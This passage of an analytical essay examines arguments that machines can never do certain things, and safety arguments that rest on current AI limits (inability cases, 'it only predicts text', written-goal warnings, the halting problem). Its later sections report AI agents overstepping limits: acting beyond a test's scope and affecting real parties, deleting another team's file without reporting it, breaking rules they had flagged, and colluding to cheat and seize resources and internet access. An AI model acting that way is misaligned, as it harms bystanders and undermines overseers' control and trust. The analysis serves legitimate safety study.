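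Later tests distinguished between these explanations. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on two of the puzzles. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the test included only solvable ones. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work in shorter stages. The same month, Zhao Song and colleagues gave reasoning models a Python interpreter and a place to store notes, and found that the models with these tools did better than ordinary models at every level of difficulty.

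In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave it the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one had appeared sufficiently more often than any other. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months before the Apple paper, so the difference came from how the researchers used the model and not from greater capability.

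The Apple experiments remain good evidence of what certain models could do in 2025 when they had to write out a long solution on their own. They are evidence of a fundamental barrier only if we assume that a language model must work this way. Other researchers bypassed the limit within months.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove the far more general claim that no method could learn human-like behaviour from data in a realistic amount of time, however good the hardware. They imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and can draw examples of situations paired with human responses, with no errors or gaps in the data. The engineer must find a program, within a given size limit, that is noticeably better than random guessing at responding as a person might.

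The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some efficient method always finds such a program when one exists.
2. Take a source of examples that is one of two kinds. Either a short program reproduces its responses perfectly, or every short program does no better than chance.
3. Run the method on the source and test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, the source is of the first kind, and otherwise it is of the second.
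4. Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that telling these two kinds of source apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.
5. So an efficient method would give efficient solutions to all those problems, which almost no computer scientist believes possible.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn efficiently from every possible source of examples. Applying it to people also requires assuming that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the artificial sources used in the proof. Guerzhoy thought this gap in the proof would be difficult to fix, because one would have to define "human-like" precisely and analyse the patterns that particular learning systems favour.

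This objection is decisive because no step of the proof uses any fact about people. If the proof held for human behaviour in general, it would also hold for the labels that people give to handwritten digits, which small networks learn easily. People made a similar mistake with worst-case hardness results for training neural networks.

There is also direct evidence from human behaviour, since language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues was supposed to rule out even a slight improvement over guessing. They regard existing systems as decoys that only look human-like, and a text predictor certainly falls short of a whole human mind, but beating chance is a much lower standard. The theorem still holds as a result about learning from arbitrary sources, but their conclusion about AI does not follow from it.

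### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the most sweeping recent argument. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a machine with human-level general intelligence, is mathematically impossible. They defended this view in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

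The argument depends on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The argument uses an example from the physicist Ole Peters of a process that is not ergodic. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of all gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one good and one bad round together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who each started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical gambler has 52 cents. The average over many people is therefore a poor prediction of what will happen to one of them.

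Landgrebe and Smith apply this idea to the mind:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment. Such systems are not ergodic, and the patterns in their behaviour keep changing.
2. Machine learning can guarantee good results only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.
3. No sample of past behaviour can therefore yield an adequate model of human intelligence, and nobody can write down the equations for one either.
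4. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever have general human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the mind is anything more than matter. Physicists might object that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, as Fox's argument about simulating physical systems suggests. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require knowing the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, as well as the environment with which the brain constantly interacts, and that nobody could ever obtain this information. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle.

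### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, replied to Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He found that their argument moves from one meaning of "cannot" to another. They give evidence that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, then conclude that no mathematics ever could. For the conclusion they rely mainly on the judgment of eminent physicists, and they offer nothing comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

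Rapaport's other objection is more important, because it applies even if a full model of the brain is impossible. People cope with a complicated world using incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. An AGI would only have to perform within the range of human ability, and nobody has shown that it must work as a brain does. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the moon can be reached only by ladder and that no ladder could be long enough.

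Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence is the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and that human brains can do this. But on their own view, the brain is a physical system that does it without a complete mathematical model of the world, so a changing environment cannot by itself make intelligent behaviour impossible. They would need to show that no artificial system could acquire the same ability. The difficulty of describing a brain in equations does not show this, since engineers can sometimes build a system with a human ability without modelling how people do it, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero and Go.

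The scope premise is that a machine can be intelligent only by means of an adequate model of human intelligence. No particular technology makes this premise look obvious, so it is not tied to its era in the usual way, but Landgrebe and Smith have not established it. Rapaport's own 2024 assessment that language models lacked any real ability to reason or make plans has also become dated.

### Benchmarks and new problems

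Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores are weak evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that AI developers long used to advertise new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The tests or descriptions for 82 of these problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test built to limit such memorization, leading models at first scored about 23%, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test.

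Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder problems. They concede that flawed benchmarks do not show that machines lack an ability, and that models continue to improve on tests that guard against memorisation. In a footnote, they describe language models as very effective for programming if people carefully review the output.

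They go further and predict that suitable tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training material, citing *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence that this is already obvious. FrontierMath is a good test of this prediction. It consists of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, as Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

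OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic could still suspect that some had leaked into training. But when AI systems found the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, there were no existing solutions for them to have memorised. These results refute the claim that language models cannot handle new sequences, at least in mathematics.

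Mathematics is a favourable case because its rules do not change and a program can check the results. Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with open-ended situations, such as long conversations and practical work among other people, where conditions shift and success is harder to define. They correctly warn that good results on past data do not guarantee good results later, which is a practical problem for anyone who relies on these systems. Their universal claim has not been strictly refuted, since nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as having general human intelligence. But it now rests almost entirely on their premise about modelling the human mind, which they have not proved.

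## How far the historical record can be trusted as a guide

Landgrebe and Smith belong to a long line of people who have argued that machines could never do something. Many of the others were wrong, but the well-known failures are not a fair sample of all claims of impossibility, so we can't conclude that Landgrebe and Smith are probably wrong too without looking at their premises.

### Why failed pessimism is easy to find

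A single working machine refutes the claim that no machine can do something, but no number of failed machines can prove it. Unless a theorem or physical law settles the matter, a true claim of this kind stays open. So every such claim that engineers have settled by building a machine was false, and that would be true even if most such claims were correct.

People also like to quote eminent scientists who were wrong, and rarely quote those who correctly said a scheme would not work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims of impossibility are false, and writers later quote half the false claims but only 1% of the true ones. Readers then come across 50 false claims and 9 true ones. They would think about 85% of such claims are false, when the real figure is 10%.

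*Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opens with three famous mistakes. The mathematician George Pólya thought that nobody could ever build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The post recommends lists of such failures as a remedy for overconfidence. One reader asked how anyone could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true, and the author withdrew the charge against the scientists in question. Another complained that the lists were poorly sourced and that some entries may have been true of the technology of the time. For example, there was probably little demand for computers as they existed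 in 1943.

In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a discussion on the same forum, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for cases in which a scientist was too pessimistic but could not reasonably have known better. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's careful estimate that the Sun was about 60 million years old. Kelvin assumed that the Sun got its heat from shrinking under its own gravity, which could keep it shining for only some tens of millions of years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and is powered by nuclear fusion, which nobody yet knew about. Kelvin's estimate was era-bound, much like many arguments about machines. He had even stated the scope premise in 1862, when he allowed for heat from "sources now unknown to us".

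A reader's list of examples from AI included Dreyfus, whose loss to a chess program has become a legend, and Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of computer indexing, who wrote in 1960 that machines cannot play chess "any more than they can play football". Someone else looked up the context and found that Taube thought playing a game includes something like a person's experience of it, such as seeing at a glance that a line on the board is empty. He had not claimed that machines would choose bad moves. His view is closer to Searle's position than to a forecast, and no chess result could refute it. The reader added a note that the Taube example seemed wrong.

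Correct claims that something is impossible are easy to find. For some two thousand years people tried to draw a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat the conservation of energy as a prediction that every perpetual motion machine will fail, and so far every one has. A theorem proves the first claim, and a thoroughly tested physical law supports the second. Counting failed claims of impossibility would not have helped anyone identify either one as sound.

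### Optimists who generalised from small problems

People who expected too much of machines made errors just as large. In November 1957 Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In the same talk, published in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), he forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to AGIRecord, an online catalogue of failed AI predictions, the strongest programs were still well below master level in 1968. Deep Blue's victory came thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

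Simon based his forecasts on recent results and the speed of research. A program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Chauvet notes that one of its proofs was considered more elegant than the original.

Simon also forecast that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can have it even if machines do everything better. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast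 about jobs but leaves his forecast about machines' abilities unchanged.

Rosenblatt was equally bold. In the summer of 1958, he introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the *New York Times* headline from that July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". A year earlier, Rosenblatt had written in a report that Chauvet quotes that such devices should ultimately be able to form concepts and translate languages. The machine he presented in 1958 could never translate languages, though networks with many layers now do.

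These optimists had a method that worked on small problems, and they assumed that large problems differed only in size. Like a scope premise, that assumption extends what is true of the cases someone has tried to all cases. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling it the "first-step fallacy". The computer scientist Danny Hillis, who found the MIT laboratory growing explosively in 1974, recalled that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Dreyfus saw this error clearly in others, but he made the opposite one when he took the failure of symbolic programs on hard problems as a fact about digital computers in general.

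### Studies of past predictions

Armstrong and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to learn from the record. They used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and the predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern.

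This database has its own selection problem. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of it and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. So the pattern may partly reflect the habits of those groups.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous predictions for hidden assumptions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Its organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organisers were leading experts with a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no experience of computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal should, by any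 reasonable standard, have been more reliable than Dreyfus's report, but that it proved less reliable. Five cases chosen for their fame cannot establish how often outsiders beat experts, but this comparison shows that credentials are weak evidence where forecasters get little feedback.

The same study shows why forecasters should not grade their own predictions. Nine volunteers assessed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, divided into 172 statements. They judged a statement true or weakly true 42% of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 as correct in his own review.

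Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of well-known forecasts and read them in context to test the view that AI has always been overhyped, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers often exaggerate it. For example, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about specialised commercial programs. So people tend to remember the most quotable versions of failed forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Muehlhauser admits that his study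 was not systematic, and that he cannot know how the old arguments would have struck him before he knew the outcome.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, fell furthest below the outcome, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Some of the forecasts were:

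| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
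| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd explains his own misses by saying that progress sped up around 2024 and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. If other forecasters did the same, the rows of the table are not independent, and they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

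Two other results show that forecasters do not always underestimate technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a different group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. That group was far off on only one test, a cybersecurity benchmark, where its forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 overestimated the development of climate technology. Todd's ranking does not show that company leaders are generally the best guides, because it covers only 18 months, and Simon and Rosenblatt also led the most advanced projects of their day.

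### Wrong about the date or about the possibility

Simon was wrong about when a computer would be chess champion but right that one could be. Wilbur Wright was also wrong only about a date: his estimate for human flight was almost fifty years too late. Bar-Hillel was wrong about a possibility when he wrote that no imaginable program could work out what "pen" meant. Errors about dates and errors about possibility are poor evidence about each other. The lack of a computer champion by the end of 1967 was not evidence that computers could never win. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) observed that the world was still some distance from the future Simon had described, which was true but did not indicate what AI would do in mathematics six years later.

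In a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, the speakers talked past each other on this point. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing AI programs. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static and "based on computers as they are today". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had identified the weakness in arguing from the limits of those programs to the limits of all computers, but he had no answer to Pierce's question.

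Shannon, who was on the same panel, distinguished limits in principle from the limits of existing technology better than most. He thought that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, if the brain is a machine and someone could describe it in full detail. But he suspected that translation and pattern recognition would need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. Neural networks fit that description, although they run on ordinary digital computers. In 1963 he correctly predicted that simulated nerve cells would produce no spectacular results for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

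A critic can also be right about a method for decades and still be wrong about machines in general. Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report unconvincing, but judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Those criticisms would have been useful to a government deciding in 1965 whether to pay for translation by hand-written rules, but accepting Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers as well would have badly misled it about neural networks.

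Finding the false premise in an argument for a limit does not show how long the limit will last. Hawkins knew in 1961 that networks with several layers escape the limits of one layer, but 25 years passed before researchers had a practical way to train them. Armstrong and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by distinguishing grind, which is more work of a familiar kind, from insight, which requires a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but not insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. It was still open when they wrote in 2014, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Within five months, researchers had found ways around the failures that Apple reported in June 2025, whereas Bar-Hillel's obstacle to translation lasted about sixty years. In both cases, the limit belonged to a particular way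 of using machines.

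## Safety arguments that depend on how present AI systems are built

Claims about what machines cannot do also appear in arguments about AI safety. A company may argue that its model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious damage. A critic may argue that nobody could ever specify human values well enough for a machine to pursue them. Either argument can start from an accurate description of current systems and stop holding as those systems change.

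### Safe because unable

AI developers often argue from inability:

1. To cause a certain catastrophe, a model would need a certain ability.
2. The model does not have that ability.
3. So the model will not cause that catastrophe, whatever it is inclined to do.

This argument does not depend on the model's motives, which are harder to measure than its abilities. Line 2 is about one particular model, so this is not an in-principle argument, but it becomes something like one if people keep relying on it after the model has changed.

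Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that their developers did not intend. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also claimed that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in many of the remaining cases. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

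METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

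The finding therefore concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. By the time the review appeared, 97 days later, the company had released a newer one. If the reviewers had trusted the safeguards, their confidence might have carried over to a more capable model behind the same safeguards. But their confidence rested on the models' limited capabilities, which each new model is meant to improve, so it does not carry over.

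The evidence for line 2 has also become harder to obtain. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

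In June METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

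An upper bound on a model's abilities is hard to establish. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, but one that fails might succeed with different instructions, other tools or more time. The small model that later solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, for example, did so only because researchers asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. So line 2 can become false without any change to the model's weights.

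For these reasons, a finding of inability should name the model, its tools and the date, and should be renewed regularly. METR (2026) argues in a progress report that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale. The right interval is hard to choose because it has to be shorter than the time an ability could take to grow from clearly insufficient to sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own case, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

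The argument also covers only the harms that require the missing ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. None of these actions was catastrophic, so they do not contradict METR's finding, but a model with limited capabilities was still able to take them.

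Some arguments from inability do last. Suppose someone encrypts a message by adding a random letter to each of its letters, keeps the list of random letters secret, and never uses the list again. The encrypted text could equally well have come from any message of the same length, so no machine, however intelligent, can work out the original from that text alone, though a capable machine might still steal the list. Here line 2 rests on a theorem that Shannon published in 1949, not on a test of current machines.

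### "It only predicts text"

Another common reassurance is that a language model only predicts text, so it has no aims and cannot pursue anything harmful. METR's reviewers asked what particular models could do, whereas people who make this argument infer what a model must lack from how it is trained, without measuring what it can do. The argument therefore seems to hold for models built at any time, but it assumes that every language model will be a pure text predictor.

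The claim that a language model only predicts text was nearly true of GPT-2 in 2019. Developers have since added training that rewards models for completing tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, and have connected the models to tools that act on computers. Similar training made AlphaGo Zero, which only outputs Go moves, choose moves that win. Even for a pure predictor, the inference that it could not pursue goals or act was weak, because predicting what a determined person would write next means producing text that serves that person's aims. If another program runs that text as commands, the prediction leads to actions.

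A cybersecurity test at AISI shows why the label is a poor guide to behaviour. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), recounts that a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept looking for a way to finish it. It wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A system that keeps trying new means to reach the same result has an aim in the sense that matters for safety. Behaviour may never settle whether it wants anything in the way a person does, which is a question like Searle's about understanding. Still, learning to predict text does not by itself give a model one goal that it pursues in every conversation.

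Other reassurances also drew on the technology of their time. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected many of them, including the argument that AI systems were fairly simple mathematical objects that improved mostly through more data, and so seemed unlikely to lead to AI that improves itself. They replied that new methods could change this. By 2026 Claude was leading 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a critic's list of concerns in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People still supervise that work, so AI does not yet improve itself unaided, but the argument's description of how AI improves is out of date.

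### Warnings about a machine with a written goal

The best-known older warnings imagined a machine that maximises a goal someone has written into it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess could become dangerous without special precautions. He reasoned that it would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to acquire resources such as computing power, because they would help it win more games. It would do so even though nobody had asked it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and added that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.

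Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the problem in a 2017 talk with the enchanted broom from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In his example, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and it acts to maximise its expected score. When it is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket might raise that to 0.999. The score includes no penalty for flooding the workshop, so the broom keeps adding water. The apprentice could add such a penalty, but the score would still leave out the furniture, the neighbours and everything else that people care about.

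This difficulty has the same form as Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, except that what is too long for anyone to write is a list of values rather than a universal encyclopedia. Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operations and memory addresses. He saw this as a reason to look for other methods, including having the machine learn values, but he considered those unsolved as well.

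Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 post on LessWrong that language models counted against some earlier arguments about AI safety. GPT-4 could usually judge whether an outcome described in plain English was good or bad about as sensibly as most people. Developers therefore had something close to a working function from outcomes to human judgments of them, without writing it by hand and well before anyone had built a superhuman machine. Barnett claimed that earlier writers had expected it to be very hard for people to get human values into a form that a computer could use, and that this had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that those writers thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, or that AI was now safe.

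Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that the worry had always been about what a machine would act on. They argued that a superhuman machine would know what people value, since that helps it predict them, but that this knowledge would not make it care. Earlier writing partly supports their account of the worry. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI might fully understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal as they had coded it.

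They also argued that a judge that does well on ordinary cases may fail when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge scores highest. The Go program KataGo failed this way against an opponent trained to look for its mistakes.

Barnett was right about specification. The premise that people must write values down by hand reflected the technology of its time, as did the same premise about common sense. Developers now routinely train networks to predict which answers people prefer. But this leaves open what the machine does with its knowledge, as those who replied to Barnett correctly pointed out. The older texts contain claims about both specifying values and what a machine does with its knowledge of them, and the success of language models bears directly only on the claim about specification.

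### The evidence from cheating

Tests in 2026 bear on the other claim. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI counted a run as cheating when a model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. 茄子 reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or 67 of its 475 runs. These figures are lower bounds because the automatic monitor could miss cases.

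Ignorance of the rules does not explain all of this. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models could identify what people wanted but did something else, as the replies to Barnett had said a machine might. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the summer's hacking incidents to failures of operational security and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles the broom's, although these models had not been given a written score like the broom's for filling a cauldron.

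A broader comparison complicates the picture. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one of them, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. An agent cheated by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The results differ enormously between models:

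| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these are recent language models, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so building AI in this way does not necessarily produce a high rate of cheating. Cheating also does not simply increase with capability, since some of the most capable models in the table cheat least. AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends largely on the particular training methods, including alignment training, and not just on capability. This is evidence against any version of the older warnings in which intelligence and a goal are enough to produce ruthless behaviour, whatever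 else the developers do.

A lower cheating rate is weaker evidence that the problem is solved. A capable model may cheat less because it can complete these tasks honestly. If so, it could cheat more on tasks that are too hard for it. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests only because training has taught them to game such tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes such gaming less likely but does not rule it out. AISI also points out that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if models cheat no more often.

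Omohundro's more specific prediction, that machines would seek resources whatever their goal, has some support. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe groups of OpenAI agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The three are committed advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The agents may also have picked up these habits from particular training tasks rather than from a general drive. But internet access helps with so many tasks that a system rewarded for success has a reason to seek it, even if nobody has written its goal down, so this part of the warning did not depend on hand-written goals. The warning would be much weaker if developers found training that reliably stopped models from exceeding their authority, even when doing so would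 help them succeed. Systems without that training would still have a reason to take resources, because resources are useful for most goals.

### What the halting problem rules out

A third group of arguments claims to prove mathematically that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a well-known example in 2021, under the title *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. It builds on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument goes like this:

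1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, it always correctly answers whether running the program would harm anyone.
2. Take any program P and input x. Write a new program, Q, that first runs P on x inside a sealed simulation, where P can affect nothing. If P stops, Q then does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam.
3. Q does harm if P stops on x, and does none if P runs forever.
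4. So the checker's answer about Q would also show whether P stops on x, and this works for every P and x.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so there is no perfect harm checker.

For example, suppose P goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To classify Q correctly, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The argument does not depend on the meaning of "harm", and Rice's theorem extends it to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have.

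The proof is sound and, like the Gödelian arguments, contains no reference to neural networks. Strictly, it applies only to machines with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle find out whether a program stops by running it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is no help in practice.

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. It still allows a proof that a particular program is safe, and a cautious checker that approves a program only when it finds such a proof. Such a checker will reject some harmless programs, which may be acceptable. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without ever making a mistake, but antivirus software is still useful.

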